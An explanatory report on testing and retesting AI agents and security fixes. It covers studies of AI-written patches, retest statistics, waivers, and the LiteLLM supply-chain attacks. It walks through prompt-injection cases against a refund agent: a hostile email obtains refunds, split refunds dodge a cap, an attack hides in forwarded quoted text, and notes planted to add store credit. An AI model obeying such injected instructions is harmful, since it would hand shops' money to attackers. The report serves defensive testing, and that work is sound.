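AI agents now write many security patches, and the evidence on their quality is harder to interpret. In Patch the Planet, agents write the patches while Trail of Bits' engineers direct the agents and check the results. By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 of these submissions and merged 126. They accepted 91 of those without any revision that affected security and asked for such a revision in 33. The other two were unclear. Those 33 should not be compared with the 12.5% for human developers, because some revisions widened a fix that already worked, and the maintainers judged different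 software by different standards.

The firm then checked whether its merged patches had broken anything. By October it had confirmed 21 regressions (new defects in something that used to work) in a little over 130 merged submissions, or roughly one for every six. Sixteen broke a function, four broke builds or tests, and one slowed the software down. None broke a security protection, which is reassuring, but the rate is high for a customer who depends on the software. A retest that only repeated the original attack would have caught none of these regressions.

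One case suggests that people and agents make the same mistakes when fixing bugs. An agent wrote a patch for a memory bug in the web server freenginx. The patch missed one vulnerable path and introduced a crash that could occur when a request timed out. The maintainer rejected it and wrote a separate fix, which covered every path but introduced the same crash. Both fixes made the server release a piece of code later, and neither author had traced what happened when it did.

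In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches for six recent vulnerabilities. The password manager company excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. Of the remaining patches, 26.0% removed the vulnerability without introducing a new security problem or an unwanted change in behaviour. Another 20.1% removed it but changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or did both.

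Trail of Bits called the headline figure misleading, and it was partly right. 1Password had picked vulnerabilities with complex fixes, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 60% among them. In 22% of the data, the model was instructed to apply the wrong fix, and in 36% it could not run any code. Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument, since it sells security work and runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, but anyone can check these points in the published data. 1Password found that accurate guidance raised the success rate only to 31%, so the bad prompts don't explain most of the failures.

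In Trail of Bits' recount of the trials where models could run code and weren't told to apply the wrong fix, 86% of patches blocked the attack that 1Password had supplied. The 26% figure comes from a different set of trials, so the two aren't directly comparable. But a tester who only replayed the known attack in a retest would report about 86%. The models were told to stop once their patch blocked that attack, while the graders also checked paths that the attack didn't touch.

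Other measurements fall in between. In early 2026, the best set-ups in Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* correctly patched about 45 of 63 real-world vulnerabilities, and the weakest about 36. That benchmark is designed for variety rather than difficulty. Gatti, in *CVE-Bench*, tested five models on twenty known vulnerabilities and repeatedly saw plausible patches that fixed one branch of the faulty logic but left another vulnerable. For ordinary bug fixes, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed a benchmark's automated tests, even after adjusting for how often they reject human work. Those patches came from 2024 and 2025 agents, and some objections concerned style, so the figure probably overstates the problem today.

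None of these studies measured fixes for prompt injection. Such fixes are presumably harder to get right than the average patch, because the developer often can't trace the flaw to a specific line of code.

### How many clean tries are enough

Before marking F-2 "resolved", the company's developer sent the reviewers' email to release 2.4 ten times. The attack failed every time, whereas it had succeeded in 12 of 40 earlier tries, so the flaw appears to be fixed.

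Ten clean tries are some evidence that the fix worked, because if the success rate were still 30%, they would happen less than 3% of the time. But the fix might have reduced the rate without removing the weakness. Suppose the developer had only added a line to the system prompt telling the agent not to split refunds, and this had halved the rate to 15%. The agent would then pass all ten tries with probability 0.85^10, or about one time in five. The bound for clean runs derived earlier shows that ten clean tries are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, which is close to F-2's original 30%.

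| Clean tries | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of passing if the true rate is 15% | If it is 5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 4% | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | under 0.01% | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 tries without a success. Showing that it succeeds less than 1% of the time takes 299. The success rate before the fix is also uncertain. Twelve successes in 40 tries are consistent with a true rate between about 17% and 47%, and at 17% an unfixed agent would pass ten tries in a row about one time in six.

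An attacker can send many emails at almost no cost, so even a 1% success rate is worth ruling out. A tester can automate 299 tries, and for F-2 a short program can judge each one by adding up the refunds, so the extra runs take little work. They take more when a person has to read every reply to decide whether the attack worked.

Language models can do some of that reading, but they make mistakes on this kind of question. In the 1Password study, models that graded their own patches agreed with human reviewers on the full outcome in only 65.9% of the cases people checked. The official fix for the Linux vulnerability contained a small error, which 248 of the generated patches repeated. The automated grader detected it in 24 of them. If a model judges a retest, the record should name the model and state how many of its verdicts a person checked.

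Retesting F-2 depends less on statistics because the real fix in release 2.4 is in the harness, which now adds up the refunds on each order. The tester can bypass the model and call the refund tool directly with three payments of $80, the second of which must wait for approval. If it does, and the tester finds no other way to pay in the code, it hardly matters how often a customer persuades the model to try. Fifty-nine emails are then plenty to confirm that the parts work together. F-1 can't be retested this way because its fix is a filter that has to recognise hostile text, and the filter's success rate can only be estimated by trying it.

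### Variants of the attack

An agent that resists the same malicious email 299 times may still fail against a reworded version, which an attacker would try next. A tester who replays only the original email is checking only whether the developer has blocked that message.

1Password gives an example from conventional software. In one of its six vulnerabilities, user input reached a component that could run it as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the input, which stopped the known attack but left the component in place, where other input might still have reached it. A correct fix would have replaced the component with a restricted version. More than a third of the patches that counted as removing the vulnerability had a weakness of this general kind.

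The cause of the weakness suggests which variants to try. F-2 existed because the harness did not connect refunds that belonged together, so the tester should look for other ways to keep them apart:

- two emails on different days, in case the total starts again with each conversation
- two requests at the same moment, in case both pass the check before either counts
- one order placed as a guest and claimed later from an account

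For F-1, which depends on how the model and the filter process text, the variants would change the wording, language or position of the instructions. Trail of Bits's published checks for patches require at least one variant that reaches the same failure by a different route. That minimum seems low for an agent, because rewording an attack takes a minute.

With a fixed budget, testers should usually spend more time trying different variants than repeating one. Ten variants with 30 tries each take about as long as 299 tries of a single email. A variant that fails all 30 tries could still succeed almost 10% of the time, so the result for each variant is less precise, but the tester has covered ten routes instead of one. The tester should write some of the variants after reading the fix and not show them to the developers beforehand, because a filter tuned on the June emails will stop those emails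 but may miss others.

### The retest of release 2.4

On 20 July the reviewers work through all five findings, using the same test environment and accounts as in June.

| Finding | Change in release 2.4 | What the reviewers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 (high): hostile email gets an undeserved refund | A filter on incoming mail | June email failed 59 times out of 59; the same text inside a forwarded message worked in 4 of 30 tries | Partly fixed |
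| F-2 (high): small refunds avoid the limit | The harness adds up refunds on each order | Read the code, called the tool directly, sent 59 emails and then variants; nothing got through | Fixed |
| F-3 (medium): one customer can look up another's order | The lookup checks who placed the order | Read the code and tried each test customer's account on the other's orders | Fixed |
| F-4 (medium): text from one customer reaches others through the notes | None | Repeated the June attack, which still worked | Not fixed |
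| F-5 (low): the log doesn't link refunds to emails | The log stores the email's identifier with each refund | Made 15 refunds and traced each one back | Fixed |

F-1 shows why retests include variants of the original attack. The developers had replayed the June email, seen it fail and marked the finding "resolved" in good faith. But their filter reads the top message and skips quoted text, and customers often forward messages to support. The attack is less reliable than it was, but it still works about one time in eight when placed in quoted text, and any customer can try it.

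The company's website now says of the review, "Independent experts tested our agent. All five findings addressed." A buyer would most likely take this to mean that all five weaknesses are gone, but two remain, and one of them has a high severity. The company could defend the wording, because experts did test the agent, each of the five tickets has a reply, and "addressed" has no agreed meaning. But the reply to F-4 is that the team will look at it later, and the Trail of Bits procedure gives a finding without any relevant change the status "not addressed".

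A count such as "three of five fixed" would be better, but it doesn't show which three. The company could instead write: "On 20 July 2026 the reviewers retested release 2.4. F-2, F-3 and F-5 are fixed, F-1 (high) is partly fixed and F-4 (medium) is not fixed." This takes one more line and gives an attacker no useful detail. It also gives the version and date, so a buyer using release 2.6 can see that it describes older software.

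F-1 goes back to the developers, who have to extend the filter to quoted text, and it will then need another retest with new variants. The company would rather not fix F-4 until it rebuilds the notes feature. The company can wait, but the reviewers' "not fixed" result stays in the record, and the decision to accept the weakness needs a separate entry.

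## How are unfixed findings waived, and why must waivers expire?

The refund company doesn't want to fix F-4 in July. This weakness lets text from one customer's email enter the agent's notes and affect other customers' requests. The company plans to rebuild the notes feature by the end of September, so it would soon throw away any repair to the old one. Leaving F-4 open until then may well be sensible, but someone has to make that decision and record it in a waiver, with the reason and the date it ends.

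Companies leave findings open for other reasons too. A supplier may not have released a fix, or the fix may break something customers rely on. Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP POA&M Benchmarks* (2026) covers 12 assessments the firm completed between January 2025 and June 2026. Eleven left at least one item open, with a median of about six. This is a small sample from one assessor, but it suggests open findings are normal.

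### What a waiver records

The company's waiver for F-4 looks like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-4 (medium): text from one customer reaches others through the notes |
| Affected versions | Releases 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Reason | A planted note can't cost a shop more than $100 per order unless a person approves it |
| Compensating control | The harness adds up all refunds on an order and stops at $100; the reviewers tested this on 20 July |
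| Approver | The finance director, by name |
| Start date | 20 July 2026 |
| End date | 30 September 2026 |
| Early cancellation | The waiver ends at once if the cap changes, if the agent gets another way to give customers money or credit, or if anyone exploits F-4 |
| When it ends | The company switches the notes off until a tester has verified a fix |

The reason for a waiver has to be a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that a planted note can cost at most $100. Anyone who knows how the cap works can tell when that stops being true, whereas nobody can check whether "low priority" still holds. The last field matters because an end date with no consequence is only a reminder. The sample report from Trail of Bits lists an accepted finding as open but shows no end date, so a reader of such a report would have to ask the client for one.

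The person who approves a waiver needs authority over the risk, and the engineer who would otherwise write the fix doesn't have it. NIST's guide to managing risk in federal systems, SP 800-37, reserves this decision for an "authorising official", a senior person who answers for running the system and can't delegate the decision. NIST's control catalogue allows an organisation to accept a risk with a justification, but calls for a plan of action if it intends to fix the weakness later. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, puts "Accept risk when applicable" last in its list of steps for handling a weakness, after finding the money and setting a completion date.

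Even the finance director's authority is doubtful here, because the shops that use the agent would lose the money. The company should at least tell them about the waiver, or promise to cover their losses.

### When the reason fails early

On 1 September the company switches on a new tool in release 2.4 that lets the agent give customers store credit. The harness counts refunds towards the cap but not credit. An attacker can now send an email that leaves an instruction in the notes, telling the agent to add $300 of credit to the attacker's account whenever anyone asks about a delivery. Other customers' ordinary emails about deliveries would then trigger the credit.

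The reason for the waiver is now false, 29 days before the waiver's end date. The release number hasn't changed, so the "affected versions" field doesn't show that anything is different. The outcome depends on how the company wrote the waiver. Suppose also that the rebuild of the notes feature is delayed until the new year.

| Date | End date and early-cancel rule | End date only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
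| 20 July | F-4 is open, risk accepted | The same | The same |
| 1 September | The waiver ends; the company must switch off the notes or make a new decision | The waiver stays in force for a reason that is no longer true | As with an end date only |
| 30 September | Any new waiver reaches its own end date | The waiver ends; someone has to look at F-4 and may notice the credit tool | Nothing happens |
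| December | F-4 is fixed, switched off or freshly approved | The same, after a month of exposure | The record still gives the refund cap as the reason |

Under the early-cancel rule, the company might extend the cap to store credit, have someone test it, and ask the finance director to sign a new waiver with the same end date. That would delay the new tool by a few days, which is reasonable because the tool caused the problem.

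The rule needs a trigger, because the engineers who add the credit tool may never have heard of F-4. A script in the release process could compare the agent's list of tools with the list in each open waiver and, if they differ, block the change until the approver has looked at it. The waiver still needs an end date because nobody can foresee every event that should cancel it. For example, attackers might find a way around the cap without the company changing anything.

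### False positives and lowered severities

A false positive is a report of a weakness that doesn't exist. A lowered severity means the weakness exists but would do less harm than first rated, so the company usually gets longer to fix it. With a waiver, the company agrees that the weakness exists and decides to leave it unfixed. If the reviewers' attack on the notes had worked only because of a fault in the test environment, F-4 would be a false positive. If the company argued that the refund cap makes F-4 a low-severity finding, F-4 would still need a fix.

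These decisions are tempting to mix up because a false positive needs no end date and isn't counted as an open finding. FedRAMP (2026) rules out one version of this mistake by restricting "false positive" to vulnerabilities that are not and were not present in an exploitable state. A provider therefore can't apply the term to a real weakness after blocking the attack.

Developers often silence warnings that are correct. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) studied how developers suppress warnings from tools that look for defects in code without running it. Only a minor share of the suppressions were false positives, and a significant number added technical debt, or work put off until later. The findings a seller has ignored may therefore not be mostly scanner mistakes, even if a buyer would expect them to be.

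### FedRAMP's deviation requests and their replacement

Under FedRAMP's older process, a cloud provider tracked its open weaknesses in a spreadsheet called a plan of action and milestones (POA&M). According to FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, providers had 30 days to fix critical and high risks, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. To get an exception, a provider submitted a deviation request for a false positive, a "risk adjustment" (a lowered severity) or an "operational requirement". An operational requirement is the closest of these to a waiver. It covers a weakness that the provider can't fix, often because the fix would stop the system from working as intended.

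FedRAMP kept the three apart in the spreadsheet. A confirmed false positive moved to the "Closed" tab. An approved operational requirement stayed on the "Open" tab, and the provider had to reassess it periodically. FedRAMP didn't approve operational requirements for high-severity weaknesses.

GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* describes how one software company handled these requests. A security engineer checks whether the request is justified, and the compliance team then reviews its effect on other controls. The authorising official at the government agency that sponsors GitLab's authorisation approves or denies the request, which can take up to 30 days. GitLab is not allowed to accept the risk itself. This is a stricter rule about who can approve a waiver than the one the refund company's waiver meets, because the agency whose data is at risk makes the decision.

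A provider could also get around the procedure's ban on high-severity exceptions by first asking to lower the severity because of its compensating controls, then requesting an operational requirement at the new level. Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud providers, describes a similar route in *Managing Your Vulnerabilities, FedRAMP Style*. This is legitimate if the controls work, but both decisions then depend on the same controls. If the refund company had used its cap to lower a finding's severity and then to waive it, both decisions would have been wrong from 1 September.

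An approved operational requirement had no fixed end date. According to Coalfire, it closed only when the provider removed the conditions behind it and submitted evidence, though assessors reviewed approved requests each year. Many weaknesses seem to have stayed open for a long time. Ignyte, a compliance software company, quotes FedRAMP as saying that one reason for dropping POA&Ms was that they had mainly been used to accept weaknesses for long periods.

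#### Accepted vulnerabilities

Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, providers keep a list of "accepted vulnerabilities" instead of plans of action and milestones (POA&Ms). FedRAMP's *Agency Plans of Action and Milestones* limits agencies' POA&Ms to the agencies' own actions, such as changing how they configure a service or accepting the risk of continuing to use it.

A vulnerability goes on this list if the provider doesn't intend to deal with it fully. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) also adds any vulnerability that the provider hasn't fully mitigated or removed within 192 days of evaluating it. If these rules applied to F-4 and the company had evaluated it on 12 June, it would become an accepted vulnerability by 21 December, even if nobody had decided to accept it.

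FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets much shorter target times for many vulnerabilities, based on the likely harm, whether an attacker could probably exploit the flaw, and whether input from the internet can reach it. For a class C service, if an exploitable, reachable flaw could disrupt one agency, the provider should reduce its impact within 16 days. Partial mitigation can be enough to meet the target, so the flaw may remain afterward.

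For an ordinary vulnerability, the provider must report when it expects to reduce the risk next and whether it is overdue. For an accepted one, the provider must instead explain why it accepted the vulnerability. The required fields include no end date, no named approver and no event that would cancel the acceptance. FedRAMP advises agencies that they generally need to review an accepted vulnerability only when the provider adds it, or when a change in the agency's own use or authorisation leads to a new risk assessment. The advice does not list a new tool in the provider's product as a reason for review.

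The new rules make accepted weaknesses easier to see. Providers must report on their vulnerabilities at least monthly, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that their quarterly reports must also list the accepted ones. The 192-day rule prevents a provider from calling a fix "in progress" for years. But under that rule, a weakness is accepted automatically if the provider misses the deadline, whereas when a waiver expires, someone must decide again whether to accept the weakness.

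FedRAMP (2026) announced in June that the new vulnerability rules would become mandatory on 7 December 2026. The date is about six months earlier than planned because of a new directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Providers that still don't follow the rules after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. For now, buyers may see either an old spreadsheet or a new list.

### VEX statements

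A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement is a machine-readable record of whether a known vulnerability affects a product. Software contains many third-party components, and a flaw in one may do no harm in a particular product. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation".

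A seller should not give a waived finding the VEX status "not affected". That status means no remedy is necessary, and the statement's author must justify it, for example by showing that the product never runs the vulnerable code. The justification most open to misuse is that the product already has built-in protections. CISA accepts this only if they completely prevent exploitation by known methods and users can't switch them off. The refund cap limits the damage from F-4 but doesn't stop the attack, so F-4's status would have to be "affected", with a recommended action.

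CISA requires a VEX document to include the dates it was first issued and last updated, but defines no field for an end date. An old "not affected" statement therefore stays in circulation until its author replaces it. An author can limit the problem by naming an exact product version, but the format also allows a statement about a whole product line.

Software can also apply a VEX statement too broadly. In *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) built four small applications that used a library, which in turn used a version of Log4j with the Log4Shell flaw. A VEX statement declared that the library was not affected. Three of the applications could also reach the flaw directly from their own code, so a scanner should still have reported it. The scanner Trivy treated the statement as covering the whole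 application and cleared all three. Staff can apply a waiver too broadly in the same way if they remember that "F-4 is accepted" but forget that the finance director accepted it only for an agent with capped refunds.

### Ignore rules in scanners

The scanners Trivy, Snyk and OWASP Dependency-Check compare software components with lists of known vulnerabilities. Each lets a team hide a finding by adding an entry to a file.

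| Mechanism | End date | What happens on that date |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP operational requirement (older process) | None; periodic reassessment | The weakness stays open |
| FedRAMP accepted vulnerability | None | Nothing ends |
| VEX statement | None | Nothing ends until the author updates it |
| Trivy | Optional | The ignore rule lapses and the finding returns |
| Snyk | 30 days if the user sets none | The same, if the date is in a valid format |
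| Dependency-Check | Optional | The same |

When an ignore rule lapses, the scanner reports the finding again at its next run. If the company's build process stops on such findings, the build fails even though nobody has changed any code. The failure is annoying but useful, because someone has to deal with the finding.

If no expiry date is set, the tool's default determines how long a waiver lasts. Trivy's *Filtering* describes a rule with no date as "always valid". Snyk's *Ignore* describes a safer default of 30 days, but suggests setting the date to 9999-01-01 for a permanent ignore. In Snyk, a date in the wrong format also makes the ignore last indefinitely, so a typing mistake can turn a one-month waiver into a permanent one.

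Dependency-Check's *Suppressing False Positives* includes an example that hides every vulnerability with a severity score below 7 out of 10. Without an end date, that entry also hides any such vulnerability discovered later. A waiver should instead name the specific finding it covers.

Ignore rules also blur the difference between a false positive and an accepted risk. In Trivy's sample output, one finding has the reason "Accept the risk" and another "The vulnerable configuration is not enabled", but both have the status "ignored". Trivy shows such findings only if the user asks for them. The confusion can get worse when another program imports the results. DefectDojo collects findings from many scanners, and its *Dependency Check* explains that it marks suppressed Dependency-Check findings as "mitigated". DefectDojo also adds a "suppressed" tag, but a manager who counts mitigated findings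 would include risks that the company chose to hide.

None of these scanners would detect F-4, which isn't on any list of known vulnerabilities. The company could get the same effect by keeping the June attack in its regression set and marking it as "expected to succeed" until 30 September. After that date the test would fail until someone fixed F-4 or renewed the waiver.

### How long old exceptions last

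Good data on waivers for security findings is hard to find. The closest evidence is about exclusions in detection rules. These rules monitor a company's computers and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exclusion so that the rule ignores, for example, a particular backup program.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of these rules in *The Exclusion Ratchet*. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years, using a method that accounts for those still in place when the study ended.

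Many of those exclusions are probably still correct, since a harmless backup program may stay harmless. But maintainers don't seem to have checked the most dangerous ones first. When a rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique, its exclusions lasted about as long as those in other rules. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name just by choosing a suitable filename.

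Dhananjeyan and Kumaran attribute the pattern to how the work is assigned. Someone has the job of adding an exclusion when false alarms arrive, but nobody has the job of removing it later, which requires finding out why it was added. In one of their examples, the maintainer recorded a sound reason for the exclusion, that upgrades of an antivirus program kept raising alerts, but no condition for reviewing it. Waivers may be different because they usually need more approval than exclusions. Still, a company that gives its waivers no end date relies on someone to review them without being asked, which people rarely did in this collection.

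### Routine renewals

Critics of expiry dates say they change little because busy staff will renew every waiver without reading it. The availability of automated renewal gives this objection some support. OpenRewrite, a project that publishes automated code changes, has one that moves the end dates on Dependency-Check suppressions forward. OpenRewrite's *Update OWASP suppression date bounds* gives an example in which 1 January 2020 becomes 1 February 2020. OpenRewrite's *Add date bounds to OWASP suppressions* describes another change, which adds an end date to suppressions that lack one, 30 days ahead by default. A team could run both after reviewing its suppressions, but it could also run them every month without reviewing any.

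If waivers are very short, people will probably approve renewals in bulk. A company with 200 waivers that each last 30 days has to make about 2,400 renewal decisions a year, or nearly ten every working day. At 90 days, the number falls to about 800 a year.

Expiry can help even if most renewals are careless. If each renewal independently has a one-in-five chance of getting proper attention, a waiver that comes up for renewal every three months has a 59% chance of at least one serious review within a year. Independence is a generous assumption, because a manager who ignores a waiver once may well ignore it every time. No published study seems to have measured how often companies renew waivers, so nobody can say how realistic this estimate is.

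A company can make routine renewal harder by limiting how many times a waiver can be renewed. It might allow one renewal, after which it must fix the weakness or switch off the affected feature. This suits F-4, because the company can run the agent without notes for a while. A strict limit doesn't suit a flaw in an essential component that only a supplier can fix, because it would tempt staff to call the flaw a false positive.

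Another option is to require a more senior approver for each renewal. The finance director could approve F-4's first waiver and the chief executive its renewal. Few engineers want to explain to a chief executive why a two-month delay has become four, so some would fix the weakness instead. But senior people know less about the details. They will also sign forms as readily as anyone else if there are many, so this measure works only when waivers are few.

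The company could also publish how many waivers are open and how old they are, so that customers could press it to fix the findings. The age should be counted from the first waiver, or each renewal would make an old risk look new. FedRAMP's reports on accepted vulnerabilities come close to this, because they include when the provider detected each one, so an agency can work out its age. If the company also published how many findings it had marked as false positives or lowered in severity, it would be harder to improve the figures by relabelling findings.

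Publishing ages is probably the most useful of these measures for a buyer, because the other two depend on how strictly the company follows its own rules. If the rebuild is late and the chief executive renews F-4's waiver on 30 September, the company could write the next day: "One open waiver, medium severity, first granted 73 days ago, renewed once, ends 30 November." An attacker learns almost nothing from that sentence, and a buyer who reads it in December can ask whether the company has fixed the weakness or renewed the waiver again.

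## How can a reader tell whether an assurance claim is sound?

A statement about an open waiver helps a buyer only if it is true, and buyers rarely see the evidence behind it. The same is true of certificates. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway. LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification. The company had obtained both with help from Delve, a compliance start-up that anonymous critics had just accused of faking its customers' evidence. Even if the certificates were not based on real audits, it would not follow that a real audit would have stopped the attack.

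### The attack of 24 March

An AI gateway passes an application's requests to language models from many providers. An agent's harness may include a gateway, which typically holds the keys to every model account the agent uses. LiteLLM is a gateway that programmers can install from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's enterprise page listed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, and another page offered the reports to enterprise customers on request.

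The times below are in UTC and come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, and *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), a later explanation by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI | LiteLLM |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8, which runs whenever Python starts | Integrity360 |
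| 11:48 | Researchers at FutureSearch discover the malware after a bug in it crashes their system | Integrity360 |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report | PyPI |
| 12:44 | The attackers flood the public discussion with spam and use hijacked maintainer accounts to close it | Integrity360 |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package | PyPI |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI delete both versions | Dholakia and Jaff |

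The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times.

LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and did not receive its first report until 79 minutes after the upload. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine even later, at about 13:38. LiteLLM's mistake probably did little harm, since it told users to check everything they had installed up to 16:00.

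#### A dependency or a stolen credential?

Early reports disagreed about how the attackers got in. LiteLLM first wrote that someone might have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. Trend Micro (2026), relying on FutureSearch, also described hijacked maintainer accounts. Other reports blamed Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process.

Dholakia and Jaff explain that LiteLLM had not pinned its copy of the Trivy scanner, and that a compromised version ran during a security scan. Every step of the build shared one environment, which held LiteLLM's publishing credentials as permanent secrets, so the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers then used a stolen credential to upload their own packages directly to PyPI. PyPI and Snyk give the same sequence of events.

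The malware was only in the LiteLLM packages on PyPI. The attackers never changed the main branch of the source code, so a specialist who read it that morning would have found nothing wrong. Customers who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with fixed versions of its components, were not affected.

### Did the certificates rest on real audits?

The case against Delve comes mainly from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous article published shortly before the attack. Its writers say they work for Delve's customers. According to the article, customers had received an email saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports, and several then compared notes.

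They allege that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and sent the results to audit firms that signed them without checking. They also report from their own experience that one company could publish a page of its security measures before it had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, although the company had only run a scan, and data recovery exercises that it had never held.

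Delve denied this on 20 March. TechInformed reports that Delve said it does not conduct audits or issue fake SOC 2 reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Four days later, Delve offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. DeepDelver writes that Delve has blamed the accusations on jealous competitors.

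The denial doesn't address the main allegation, because an independent firm could have signed every report even if Delve wrote the text. To settle the matter, someone would need the auditors' working papers, which should show what evidence they requested, when they received it and what they rejected.

WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* claims that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to a shared typing error. It treats the allegations as proven, but the figure needs better support. Similar wording is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because SOC 2 reports repeat the same criteria and much of the same standard language. Identical system descriptions or test results for different companies would be far more suspicious, as would conclusions dated before the evidence.

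The price might have made a buyer suspicious too. DeepDelver says Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, then added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Atlassian estimates that testing a marketplace app costs $1,000 a day. At that rate, 200 hours would cost about $25,000, more than four times the price of the whole package. Delve might have sold at a loss to win customers, as start-ups often do, but a customer could reasonably have asked who would do the testing.

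#### The AICPA and the courts

The AICPA writes the professional rules that the audit firms allegedly broke. It can discipline its members, but only state boards of accountancy can take away a firm's licence. Its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, has published examiners' warnings about "fast and easy" SOC reports. The warnings describe pressures much like the ones in this case, but they are not rulings on Delve or on any report.

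WeMoral says that a class action followed and that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company. No court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true.

The allegations also don't establish that LiteLLM's own reports were false. DigitalToday, citing TechCrunch, reports that LiteLLM had hired Delve for two certifications and dropped it on 30 March. LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would seek new ones through Vanta, a rival of Delve, and choose an independent auditor itself. In the announcement, *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia promised recertification for both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. A company might seek recertification because it had found something wrong with its old reports, or simply because customers no longer believed them.

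### Would a genuine audit have prevented the attack?

A SOC 2 audit probably would not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. The accountant would have asked how LiteLLM controlled access to its credentials and approved changes to its software. A good accountant might have objected to permanent publishing keys in a shared environment, and removing them would have stopped the attack. But the SOC 2 criteria don't require a company to pin its scanner to a fixed version or to separate the steps of its build. The accountant might even have counted the scanner in LiteLLM's favour, since scanning for known vulnerabilities is a common control.

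Audits would also have missed a component that turned malicious the same week, because a Type II examination covers past months and an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor visits about once a year. A penetration test of the gateway would most likely have excluded the build process.

Customers' own habits made more difference. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, by PyPI's estimate, and the malicious versions averaged roughly 780 downloads a minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version. The rest presumably requested a specific version and were safe. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses packages less than, say, three days old. Customers with a cooldown would have avoided this attack, but they need an exception for urgent security fixes.

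#### The second attack

After March, LiteLLM replaced its build process, began moving to short-lived credentials and signed its Docker images. It brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate and a security firm, Veria Labs, to audit the gateway. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that an independent auditor has completed the SOC 2 examination. On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version, this time through LiteLLM's own release process.

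*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone accidentally put the master key for an internal agent platform in a public repository. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform, which ran coding agents that proposed changes to LiteLLM's software. The agents had a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of the company's whole account, which gave them far more access than they needed. The attacker took that credential and then stole those of two engineers. A release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's stolen credential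 for each step.

As a result, LiteLLM's own systems built and signed malware. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads.

This was partly a failure of record-keeping. Staff had found the weakness and decided on the fix, but no one took the minute needed to test whether the old key still worked. The relaxed approval rule was in effect a waiver, but it mattered less than the key because, as Wang points out, the attacker could have used the owner's credential to remove the rule anyway.

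A real audit might have caught the key, but only with some luck. Auditors check only some of a company's records, so the auditor would have had to pick that incident and ask for proof that the key had been revoked. The October attack is a useful check on the first story because LiteLLM had already replaced Delve, hired respected outsiders and improved its defences, and attackers still got through.

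### What makes an assessor independent

Fake audits are harmful because a buyer who relies on a report needs the assessor to have examined the evidence and been free to report problems. Several safeguards make both more likely, but a seller can appear to meet any one of them without doing so in practice.

#### Separating advice from assessment

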